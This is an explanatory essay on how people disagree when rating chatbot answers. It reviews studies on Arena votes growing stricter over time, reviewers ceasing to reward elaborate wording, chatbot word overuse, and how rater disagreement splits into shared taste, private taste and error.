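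Jiang and colleagues chose queries that invite different answers, so their results don't show how often people disagree about chatbot output in general. But such queries seem to be common. When the researchers had GPT-4o sort short English queries from real conversations, it classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. Some of the variation in ratings must also come from guessing, because the researchers told raters to follow their intuition if they were unsure.

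The paper is better known for its claim that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended queries. If the answers were that similar, its raters may have been disagreeing over small differences in wording, where guesswork would matter more. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The similarity scores in the original paper often exceed 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also score above 0.8, so raters could still have had a real choice between answers with a high similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models tend towards the same ideas to some extent, and the three results they re-examined don't include the human ratings.

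Jiang and colleagues also compared people's average scores with reward model scores, automated judges' ratings and the probabilities language models assign to the answers. They report that all three match the human averages less well on answers that people disagree about, but whether this holds depends on how one selects those answers. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

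| Answers included | Language model probability | Reward models | Automated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The 60 most disputed, by the chance that two raters give different scores | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| The 60 most disputed, by the share of raters outside the largest group | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| The 60 most disputed, by a measure of agreement corrected for chance | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

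The match with language model probability gets worse on every measure, but the match with reward models hardly changes on one of them, and the match with automated judges improves slightly on another. Selecting disputed answers may itself cause some of the drop. An answer whose scores vary widely on a scale of 1 to 5 can't have an average near either end, so the averages of disputed answers bunch in the middle, where any scoring method has more trouble ranking them.

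Automated judges also tend to hide disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a language model judging pairs from MultiPref named a winner instead of a tie for 73.1% of pairs with a preference that raters largely shared, and for 73.8% of pairs that had split them. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for split pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%). Automated judges also scored answers to unclear requests higher when they covered several readings (8.48 out of 10 on average) than when they asked the user to clarify (6.94). A developer who relied on these verdicts would see a clear result where people were divided, whether or not the division would last.

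### Age, country and politics

If disagreement comes from stable differences between people, it might vary with age, nationality or politics. *Artificial Hivemind* looked at individual answers, but other projects compare groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 participants to detailed profiles, and includes samples that match the UK and US populations. The project concentrated on conversations about values and cultural controversies, and gave participants no guidelines about what makes a response good. These choices let differences show, but people were already likely to disagree on such topics.

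Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that ordinary sampling from language models rarely produces answers that cover the whole range of people's preferences. They used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. When they drew four answers to an everyday request from a model, usually none came from the traditional end of the first scale or the security end of the second. Standard training methods also failed to learn these preferences from the PRISM dataset, because its answers were too alike. Raters who agree on the best of four secular answers might have disagreed if one answer had been religious.

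For their survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues wrote and edited answers to express different values. YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, with two at opposite ends of a value scale, one balanced, and one from a standard model. In every country, the average person was near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of four combinations of values. The English answers of 21 language models matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

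That spread partly reflects chance. About 14 of each person's 20 requests would have concerned the two value scales, roughly seven per scale. With so few, people choosing at random would also scatter around the middle, and a few would land in every corner. The team's larger Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, can help check this. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, which makes it easier to distinguish reasoned choices from guesses.

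*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measures how much model rankings differ between demographic groups on HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research recruitment company Prolific. In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner overall and on four qualities. The researchers compared each model's rank within a group with its rank among everyone. Across 28 models, the average shift was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did best among older users.

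These shifts are fairly small. If a group's ranking were unrelated to the overall one, the average shift among 28 models would be about 9.3 places. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, so a slight change in votes could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger people may have ranked models differently because they talked about different things. In that case, the age gap would be weak evidence that younger and older people would judge the same answer differently. All three authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

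Another way to compare groups is to measure how often they favour opposite models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) does this with Arena's votes and reports substantial differences between groups. But the measure ignores the size of the majorities. If 60% of younger raters prefer answer A and 60% of older raters prefer answer B, the groups have opposite favourites. Yet two younger raters would disagree 48% of the time, and a younger and an older rater only 52% of the time, so knowing a rater's age would hardly help to predict their choice.

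The evidence therefore supports critics who say that differences between groups are often small compared with the differences within them. This weakens the case for dealing with disagreement by giving each age group or country its own leaderboard. It weakens the broader claim that disagreement persists much less, because two people of the same age and nationality can want different things from a chatbot. But because group membership explains so little of the disagreement, supporters of that claim have to show that the rest comes from stable individual preferences and not from error.

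### Whether the disagreement will last

Hume also expected unpractised judges to disagree, so disagreement among today's raters isn't evidence against his view. The studies above mostly compare different people's judgements from the same period. Chatbots are recent enough that many of those raters may have been close to beginners.

A better study would ask the same raters to judge the same answers again. HUMAINE participants could return for later rounds, but Petrova and colleagues gave them a new, randomly chosen pair of models each time. Arena's votes cover a longer period, but its voters mostly judge new answers too. The World Values Survey tracks people's beliefs and priorities in life over the years, but these may be more stable than their opinions of a chatbot's formatting.

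Without such a study, supporters have to argue from the causes of disagreement, some of which look more durable than others. Religious and secular people will probably still want different kinds of comfort in ten years. Preferences about length and format are harder to predict. Someone who likes numbered lists today may have a settled preference, or may tire of them after reading more.

A taste for simple explanations should fade in each person who learns the subject, but it may persist in the population as new learners arrive. A student who wants a gentle introduction to Schrödinger's cat may prefer the technical version two years later, but by then new students will want the gentle one. Similarly, when Hume's reader moves from Ovid to Tacitus, other twenty-year-olds are still reading Ovid. If researchers kept asking the same 100 students about the two explanations, they might see the disagreement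 disappear, but if they sampled new users each year, they would keep finding the same split.

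## The case that the standard itself moves

On the third view, newcomers' standards change too, even though each new group of physics students may want the same gentle introduction to Schrödinger's cat. Someone who first tries a chatbot in 2026 has probably heard what chatbots can do, and expects more from an answer than a first-time user did in 2023. If so, people's verdicts on an old answer could keep changing and never settle.

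### Two ways for a standard to move

One explanation is that people judge things against what they are used to. The psychologist Harry Helson developed this idea as adaptation-level theory, and Chen and colleagues use it to explain why Arena's voters became harder to please. A person's adaptation level is a reference point that combines their past experiences of the same kind of thing, in the simplest version by averaging them. Someone who has read ten answers of quality 5 has a reference point of 5, so an answer of quality 6 seems good. After ten more answers of quality 8, the reference point is 6.5, and an answer of quality 6 seems poor. An eleventh answer of quality 8 would raise the reference point only to 6.57.

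Two other psychologists, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, called the result a hedonic treadmill. When things improve, people get used to it and their satisfaction returns to about where it was. But standards don't always rise. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where clients' average feedback scores rose sharply over time without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

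In the threshold model, with *r* for the voter's threshold and *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> for the perceived quality of the two answers, the voter presses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

A rising reference point would raise *r*, but *q* is the quality the voter perceives, so closer reading can also increase rejections by lowering *q*. Suppose a voter with a threshold of 6 rates answer A at 5 and answer B at 7. If they later learn to spot invented quotations and find one in B, they may lower its rating to 5.5 and reject both answers, though their threshold hasn't moved. Chen and colleagues call the voter "pickier" in either case. The difference would matter to Hume, because a voter who notices more flaws has become a better judge, while one who has merely got used to better answers may not have. Rejections can also rise without any change in the voter, for example because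 people ask harder questions.

The other explanation is that the features people treat as signs of quality become less informative. According to signalling theory, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants, a sign is informative because it is hard to produce. Suppose half of all essays are good, and that 80% of the good ones but only 30% of the bad ones are polished. A polished essay then has a 73% chance of being good. Once chatbots can polish anything, those shares might rise to 95% and 90%, and the chance would fall to 51%. A sensible reader would then give polish much less weight.

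If polish becomes a less reliable sign of quality, people may come to prefer a plain answer to a polished one they would once have chosen. A higher threshold wouldn't reverse their preference in this way. If both changes are happening, scores and choices would both go out of date, though for different reasons.

### Arena's votes on unchanged models

To find out whether voters had become pickier, Chen and colleagues used Arena's public log of about 1.8 million votes. They kept the 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models had fixed versions, and left out model names that could point to an updated model. The fixed versions were either dated snapshots that companies publish as unchanging, such as GPT-4-0613, or models whose developers had released the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

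They then tracked each pair of models over time. On average, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Weak models joining the site can't explain this, because a new model adds new pairs without affecting the old ones. By August 2024, voters were 17.8 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair than in May 2023.

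Few pairs lasted that long. About half the votes came from pairs judged over roughly two months or less, so the long trend combines many short ones. Among pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month. In a simpler check, the rejection rate rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Overall, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

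Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would probably score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the rejection rate stayed about the same, as the treadmill account predicts. Rejections made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, including votes on the newest models.

### Ruling out other causes

The rise in rejections could have come from harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, changes to the website, or a different mix of voters. The table shows how fast rejections rose when the researchers allowed for each of these.

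| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed for | All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | All votes, adjusted for language, code, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Models whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 |
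| Changes to the website | Votes between one major page change and the next | 2.61 |
| Changes to the website | Votes between any two page changes | 1.03 |
| Different voters | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Different voters | Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Prompts are the hardest of these to rule out, because the log doesn't include their text. It does include labels for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, which a language model assigned by the same rules for every period. Adjusting for them hardly changed the trend. Chen and colleagues also estimated how much unrecorded features would have to matter to explain the whole rise. If selection on these were as strong as on the recorded features, prompts would have to account for about 23% of the variation in votes,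 compared with the 2% or so that the recorded features account for. The most direct check is to follow prompts that people submitted repeatedly. Rejections on these rose by 1.61 points a month, but there were so few votes that the rise could be due to chance.

A fixed model also goes out of date. A chatbot trained in 2023 has no data on the events of 2024, so its answers to questions about the news get worse without any change in the model or the voter. This probably explains a small part of the trend, since so many of the votes came from pairs that people judged for only a couple of months.

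Changes in how companies ran the models may matter more. Of 40 models checked, only eight gave answers of steady length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, for example, grew by about 6% a month, which suggests that the set-up may have changed even if the weights hadn't. Rejections of those eight models still rose, but about a third more slowly than rejections overall. The website seems a less likely cause, because rejections jumped no more around the 11 major changes to the voting page than around dates when little had changed.

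The 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month rejected more as time went on, so a changing mix of voters can't be the whole explanation. The strictest comparison, of the same voter on the same pair, rests on just 11,642 votes from 1,292 voters. Each "voter" is an internet address, so a university or an office could count as one person.

Newcomers also became stricter, which voting on Arena can't explain. They may have got used to better chatbots elsewhere, as adaptation-level theory suggests, or people who joined later may have been more demanding to begin with.

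The researchers also looked for a quick contrast effect, in which a voter who has just seen a strong model is harsher on the next pair. They found none, which is consistent with a reference point that builds up slowly, but also with any other gradual influence. The average strength of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over these months, so the effect of better models can't be separated from that of anything else that grew at the same time, such as annoyance with AI writing. The data also don't show whether voters raised their thresholds or noticed more flaws. Chen and colleagues propose testing which of these happened by using saved answers with known flaws.

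The data also end in August 2024. Two more years at the same pace would have added another 41 points to the rejection rate for a given pair, so the rise must have slowed unless people now find the old models almost useless.

### What a steady winning share can show

The Arena study measures drift rather than agreement between raters, because the log seldom contains two people's judgements of the same answers. The figure most relevant to agreement is how often the stronger model in a pair won when the voter picked a side, which was 66.7% of the time over the whole period.

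That share fell in the early months, when there were few votes and few models, to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. It then partly recovered and was flat over the roughly seven months of 2024 in the data. In those months it could have moved by no more than about two points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

This is compatible with narrowing disagreement, because voters could come to agree about which answers are better without the stronger model winning more often. The prompts differ from vote to vote, so the model's share of wins, like a leaderboard rating, can't show whether voters share one taste. If they all do, and the stronger model gives the better answer on two prompts out of three, it wins about 67% of the votes, and any two voters who saw the same answers would agree every time. If instead two-thirds of voters favour its answer on every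 prompt, it still wins about 67% of the votes, but two voters who saw the same answers would agree only about 56% of the time.

The flat share is better evidence against narrowing that comes from people casting fewer careless votes. Random votes pull the share towards 50%. If a fifth of votes in January 2024 were random and the stronger model won 70.6% of the rest, it would win 66.5% overall. Halving the random votes by August would raise that to 68.5%, which is barely consistent with the data. A large fall in carelessness is therefore unlikely, unless another change offset its effect on the share.

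The rising threshold removes votes on prompts where both answers were poor, so it could have lowered the stronger model's share of the remaining votes if that model had its biggest lead on those prompts. Hume's claim is also about people who judge often, and most of these voters had little practice on the site. Their votes came from 398,059 internet addresses, an average of about three votes per address.

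### Reviewers and elaborate wording

People can become stricter and still rank outputs in the same order. It is more of a problem for the convergence view if they stop rewarding a quality they used to reward because it has become easy to produce. The best evidence comes from academic peer review. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026; not the Zheng who co-wrote with Chen) looked at 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2025. The study tested whether reviewers still rewarded elaborate prose as chatbots made it almost effortless to produce.

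The cue was how heavily a paper's abstract used long, general-purpose words. Zheng counted the syllables in non-technical words of three or more syllables and divided by the abstract's length. A regression then estimated how strongly this measure was associated with reviewers' scores in each year, holding constant the abstract's length, technical jargon and variation in sentence length. A weight of +0.142 means that an abstract one standard deviation above average on this measure was associated with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher.

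The papers were changing too, so a falling weight alone wouldn't show that reviewers had changed. Zheng therefore compared the human scores with 81,850 machine reviews, all generated between February and April 2025. If the same machine rated the 2018 and 2025 papers by the same rule, any change in its weight must come from the papers. Subtracting the machine's trend from the human trend should leave the change in the reviewers.

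| Year | Weight in human scores | Weight in machine scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 |

The human weight fell to about zero, while the machine's stayed about the same. The yearly figures are noisy, especially in the early years, which have fewer papers. The human weight had already fallen to +0.018 in 2020, long before ChatGPT, and then partly recovered. Zheng therefore relies on the trend over all eight years, in which the human weight fell by 0.010 a year relative to the machine's. As a check, the same analysis with 40 lists of random words in place of the elaborate ones showed no comparable fall.

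The comparison is valid only if the machine applied one rule throughout, both sets of scores cover the same papers, and changes in the papers shift the human and machine weights in the same direction.

There is some doubt about the first. Zheng says a single prompt produced the machine reviews, but *Gen-Review* (2025), the dataset they come from, lists three. One is neutral, one requires a positive review with a rating of at least 6, and one requires a negative review with a rating of 5 or lower. Zheng's study has about three machine reviews per paper, which suggests it includes all three kinds. The trend would still hold if every year had the same mix, but the prompts would have restricted two-thirds of the ratings to part of the scale. The model may also have had more information about the older papers, if its training data included later praise of them.

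The assumption about changes in the papers is harder to defend. Even if reviewers only ever cared about the research, elaborate wording could have gone with high scores in 2018, because stronger researchers may also have written more elaborate abstracts. That link would disappear once anyone could get such wording from a chatbot, although the reviewers hadn't changed. A machine that gave higher scores for the words themselves would continue to do so, as this one did. The random word lists can't rule this out, because random words were never a sign of good research.

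The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. The 2023 papers were written before ChatGPT came out, yet the human weight that year was only +0.015. Abstracts didn't become much more elaborate until 2024. Zheng concludes that reviewers' standards changed before the papers did. Reviewers may have expected a lot of machine-polished prose, or such prose may already have been going out of fashion.

Even if reviewers did change, wording was never a large part of their judgement. All four measures together explained 2% of the variation in human scores in 2018 and 0.2% in 2025. The reviewers were also judging research papers, many of them written with a chatbot's help, and not AI output as such. The results also don't show whether reviewers came to agree. An average weight of zero could mean that every reviewer ignores elaborate wording, or that some still take it as a sign of skill while others mark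 it down as a sign of a chatbot. In the second case, reviewers would disagree more than before.

### Words that chatbots overuse

"Delve" is the best-known example of a word that came to suggest chatbot writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that the frequency of "delves" in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 such words that ChatGPT overused, and suspected that the overuse came partly from human feedback. If raters slightly preferred answers with these words, training could have amplified that preference.

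To test this, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT write abstracts with and without the words and asked 201 people in India which version they preferred. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the other version about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward think some participants had learned to be wary of "delve", although they treat the result as exploratory. They also acknowledge that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words probably made some abstracts worse.

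Juzek and Ward (2025) avoided that flaw in a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama model to find words that became more common after training that included human feedback. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words to 51.4. They then had Llama write hundreds of versions of each abstract and selected one with many of these words and one with few, leaving out any that contained "delve" or the other notorious words. They recruited 400 people to choose between the two, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 52.4% of the remaining choices went to the version with more of the overused words.

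This small preference may be weaker evidence than it looks. It was statistically significant in a test that treated the 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis in the same study allowed for differences between people and between abstracts. It also gives 52.4%, but with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split is still possible.

The preference also reversed for one word. When the version with more overused words included "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The word may have stood out and put people off, much as "delve" had done. But Juzek and Ward noticed the reversal only after they had the results, and they ask for more data before anyone relies on it.

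Together, these results suggest how readers might turn against a word. Raters mildly like it, training makes chatbots use it constantly, and readers learn to recognise it and start to count it against the text. But each experiment took place at a single time, so neither shows anyone's judgement changing. The raters and the critics may instead be different people who always disagreed about the word. Most of the complaints about "delve" came from richer countries, while many of the people who train chatbots live in poorer ones. ICLR reviewers also don't seem to mark papers down for such words. Zheng found that the most distinctive chatbot words became about seven times as common in abstracts, with no effect on scores.

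Raters' judgements could also move for reasons unrelated to AI's progress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who annotate distressing material for long periods may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of the choices came from raters under strain, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, that reply's overall share would rise by 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence that it happens.

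### Whether people who move together share a core

People who expect convergence can accept most of these findings. Arena's voters couldn't see one another's votes on a battle, yet they became stricter at the same time. They did so in all seven of the most common prompt languages, though more than twice as fast in Korean as in English. They also became stricter about 17 of the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. The trends were so similar that the trend on other models' pairs accounted for most of the trend on each model, which is why a frozen reference can help to correct for drift. If thousands of strangers respond to better chatbots in the same way, their judgements may have a common basis. People would then keep ranking answers in the same order, and only the lowest quality they accept would change.

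A similar reply works for cues that have become less informative. Reviewers may always have wanted careful research and only stopped treating long words as a sign of it, in which case their standard stayed the same. In support of this, Zheng found that human reviewers gave somewhat higher scores to abstracts with more varied sentence lengths, and that this preference was about as strong in 2023–2025 as in 2018–2020. Some of what reviewers reward therefore seems to last for at least eight years, even if it is a minor feature of the writing.

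All these trends are averages, which weakens the reply. Suppose every voter rejected 17% of pairs at first, and a year later the average is 31%. Every voter may have become 14 points stricter. Or half may now reject 45% while the other half still reject 17%, in which case voters disagree far more than before about what is good enough. Either change would produce the same average, and either could affect every model equally.

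The Arena data hint at such a split. In any given month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections than other votes. Newcomers also seem to have become stricter more slowly than the site as a whole. Between May 2023 and August 2024, rejections of the same pair rose by 11.6 points among first-time votes and by 17.8 points among all votes. Both estimates are uncertain by several points, so the gap may not be real. If it is, regular users and newcomers increasingly disagreed about which answers are acceptable, even though both groups were becoming stricter.

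## How much disagreement is error and how much is lasting taste

Average votes can't show how much individual raters disagree. Measuring that requires several people to judge the same output. Researchers have done this for many kinds of AI output, with results ranging from near-perfect agreement to agreement on fewer than half the items.

### Agreement on different tasks

Two early projects shaped expectations of how often raters agree. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its labellers agreed about 73% of the time on which of two answers was better. In 2023, raters comparing answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, agreed on 81% of pairs, excluding ties.

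Results from 2026 vary much more, partly because the tasks do. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether chatbots use what they remember about a user at the right times. Two annotators checked whether a remembered preference applied in each of 400 situations. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced the UPHELD benchmark, for which five annotators at a time compared a model's next turn in a conversation with a professional writer's. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's turn was reasonable.

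In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two language-processing researchers ranked research proposals from four AI systems on ten topics they knew well, using criteria such as novelty and feasibility. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Tiwari had nine people score 300 answers from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

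| What people judged | Raters per item | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a remembered preference applies (*PairPref*) | 2 | Same verdict on 99.25% of situations |
| A chatbot's turn beside a human one (Subasic and colleagues) | 5 | All five agreed on about 25% of items |
| AI research proposals (Ma and colleagues) | 2 | Same verdict on 44% of comparisons, opposite verdicts on 10% |
| Answers from a small GPT-2, out of 100 (Tiwari) | 9 | Average correlation of 0.967 between two raters |

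Putting these figures in date order would not show a reliable trend, partly because they measure different things. Five people are much less likely to be unanimous than two. If each rater has a 76% chance of giving the usual verdict on a yes-or-no question, all five will agree on about 25% of items, but any two will agree on about 63%. The UPHELD result is therefore closer to InstructGPT's 73% than it appears, although some of UPHELD's questions had more than two possible answers.

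Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one researcher called a tie and the other had a preference in 46% of comparisons. If those don't count as disagreements, the two researchers avoided contradicting each other 90% of the time. Two people who each called 36% of comparisons a tie and chose at random otherwise would avoid contradicting each other 79% of the time and give exactly the same verdict 33% of the time. The researchers did better than chance, but by less than the 90% figure suggests.

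The very high correlation in Tiwari's study may be largely due to how widely the answers varied in quality. Suppose a rater's scores typically stray by 5 points from an answer's average score. If the answers typically differ by 27 points, two such raters will correlate at about 0.97. If the answers differ by only 8 points, the same raters will correlate at about 0.72. A small model that gets some questions right and answers others with nonsense could easily produce the wider range.

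Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. The annotators in *PairPref* agreed almost completely on whether a preference applied, but less consistently on which replies were acceptable. A rater can often settle the first question by reading carefully, while the second leaves more room for opinion.

### Why better models can lower agreement

Agreement can also fall because models improve. Suppose one answer really is better than the other, and each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

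$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Two raters independently choose between two answers, and each has probability *p* of choosing the first. If *p* is 0.9, they agree 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). If *p* is 0.6, they agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), which is barely better than chance. Agreement is lower in the second case because the answers are harder to tell apart, not because the raters' tastes have changed or they have become more careless.

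If raters perceive the difference in quality with a bell-shaped error, they pick the better output 90% of the time when the true gap is about 1.28 times the typical size of that error, and 60% of the time when it is about 0.25 times. Agreement between two raters would therefore drop from 82% to 52% if the gap shrank to a fifth of its former size. If the best models of 2026 are closer in quality than the models people compared in 2023, raters could be just as good as before and still agree less. The experts on Chatbot Arena also agreed less when the two models were closer in strength.

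Subasic and colleagues saw something similar when they designed UPHELD. In a pilot study, annotators could say whether a reply was reasonable, but struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers asked only a yes-or-no question. In the finished data, agreement was highest on the two kinds of reply included as checks, which were random replies (mostly bad) and rephrased versions of the human reply (mostly good).

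Low agreement on close pairs can come from lasting differences in taste rather than from guessing. If two stories are about equally well written, a reader who likes sad endings will pick the sad one, a reader who dislikes them will pick the other, and each would make the same choice again next month.

### Separating taste from error

To separate guesswork from taste, statisticians split each score into parts. If rater *j* scores item *i* on occasion *t*, the score is

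$$x_{ijt} = \mu + q_i + s_j + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here *μ* is the average of all scores, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is how far above or below that average raters in general place the item. The variation in *q* is shared taste. The rater's severity, *s*<sub>j</sub>, is how generous or harsh they are with everything. Private taste, *p*<sub>ij</sub>, is how much more or less this rater likes this item than its general appeal and their severity would predict. The rest, *e*<sub>ijt</sub>, is error, which differs each time the rater scores the item and includes slips, moods and guesses.

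Researchers can estimate the item's appeal and the rater's severity from averages if several raters score several items. But they can't separate private taste from error unless raters score the same items at least twice, because a single score only gives the sum of the two.

Suppose Ana and Ben each give two stories scores out of ten, then score them again a month later. The table shows two possible results of the second round.

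| | First score | A month later, if the difference was taste | A month later, if it was error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, story A | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Ana, story B | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben, story A | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben, story B | 5 | 5 | 3 |

In every column, the overall average is 6, story A averages 7 and story B averages 5. Ana averages 7 and Ben 5. Story A scores one point above average and Ana is one point more generous than average, so her expected score for A is 8. She first gave it 9. In the second column she gives it 9 again, which suggests that she particularly likes it. In the last column she gives it 7, so her two scores average the expected 8 and her extra point was error. The other three scores work the same way.

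Real data fall somewhere between these extremes, and researchers describe them by dividing the total variation in scores into shares. For example, if we ignore severity, shared taste might account for 40% of the variation, private taste for 30% and error for 30%. Scores from two different raters would then correlate at 0.4, because only shared taste contributes to both. One rater's scores on two occasions would correlate at 0.7, because both kinds of taste contribute. The difference between the two correlations is the share due to private taste, and the difference between the second correlation and 1 is the share due to error.

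This also explains how a group can be very consistent while its members disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, then repeatedly split their judgements into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. With the shares above, the averages of two groups of 50 raters would also correlate at about 0.97, even though any two individuals correlate at only 0.4. This is because averaging over many people removes their private tastes as well as their errors, while averaging many scores from the same person removes only the errors.

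### Shared and private taste in faces, landscapes and art

Psychologists have studied the shares of error and lasting taste for longer in judgements of faces, photographs and art than in judgements of AI output. Johannes Hönekopp had people judge the attractiveness of the same faces twice, and concluded in 2006 that private taste mattered about as much as shared taste. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes about half the variance in judgements of attractiveness to personal taste. So people disagree a good deal even about faces, Paul Graham's favourite example of something that nearly all humans respond to.

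People disagree more about things that people have made than about natural ones. *Beautiful secrets* (Tractinsky and Klimov, 2022) reviews experiments by the psychologist Edward Vessel and his co-workers. In one, shared taste accounted for about a third of the variance in ratings of natural landscapes but only about a fifth for building exteriors. Each person's repeated ratings correlated at around 0.7. An earlier experiment by Vessel and Nava Rubin compared photographs of real scenes with abstract images. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.46 for the real scenes and 0.20 for the abstract images, while one person's repeated ratings correlated at 0.71 and 0.67.

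Subtracting these figures as above gives a rough breakdown:

| Images | Shared taste | Private taste | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scenes | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Natural landscapes | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Outsides of buildings | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Abstract images | 20% | 47% | 33% |

The shares for landscapes and buildings are rougher because they assume that people were equally consistent about both. Even so, error takes up a similar share in every row, while the split between shared and private taste varies. Even without error, raters would disagree a great deal about buildings and abstract images. This supports the view that disagreement persists, at least over the time between the two ratings. It also partly fits Hume's view, since shared taste is never close to zero.

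Higashi instead asked what private taste consists of. One person may care more than another about a quality they both like. They may want opposite things, so that what raises one person's score lowers the other's. Or their likings may be specific to particular items and follow no pattern. The first kind of difference poses the least difficulty for a common standard, because the average still favours a quality that everyone likes.

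To distinguish them, Higashi reanalysed ten public datasets of judgements about faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, with about 20,000 raters in total. Higashi used a computer model that represented each item by eight numbers, which were the same for everyone, and each person by four numbers estimated from some of their judgements. One version of the model allowed people to differ only in how much weight they gave each quality, a second also allowed opposite preferences, and a third added likings for particular items. Higashi then tested how well each version predicted the remaining judgements of people whose data had not been used to train it.

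Researchers can also separate taste from error without repeated ratings, by testing whether a person's scores for some paintings help to predict their scores for others. A slip on one painting doesn't help to predict the rater's score for another. If using the person's own scores makes the predictions more accurate than using the average rater's scores alone, the extra accuracy must come from the person's own taste or habits.

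For faces, differences in how much weight people gave to shared preferences were enough to explain their disagreements. In one dataset, 60 people each rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces, and none had preferences that ran against the group's overall. For artworks, allowing for opposite preferences improved the model's predictions. In the LAPIS dataset, 553 people scored paintings and other artworks from 0 to 100. Predictions from the average rater correlated with a person's scores at 0.43. After the model was given 100 of the person's scores, the correlation rose to 0.55 with different weights and 0.58 with opposite preferences also allowed. Squaring the correlations shows that the share of variation the model could predict rose from about 19% to 33%. So at least 14% of the variation was private taste, and the true share is probably higher, since the model can't have captured all of it.

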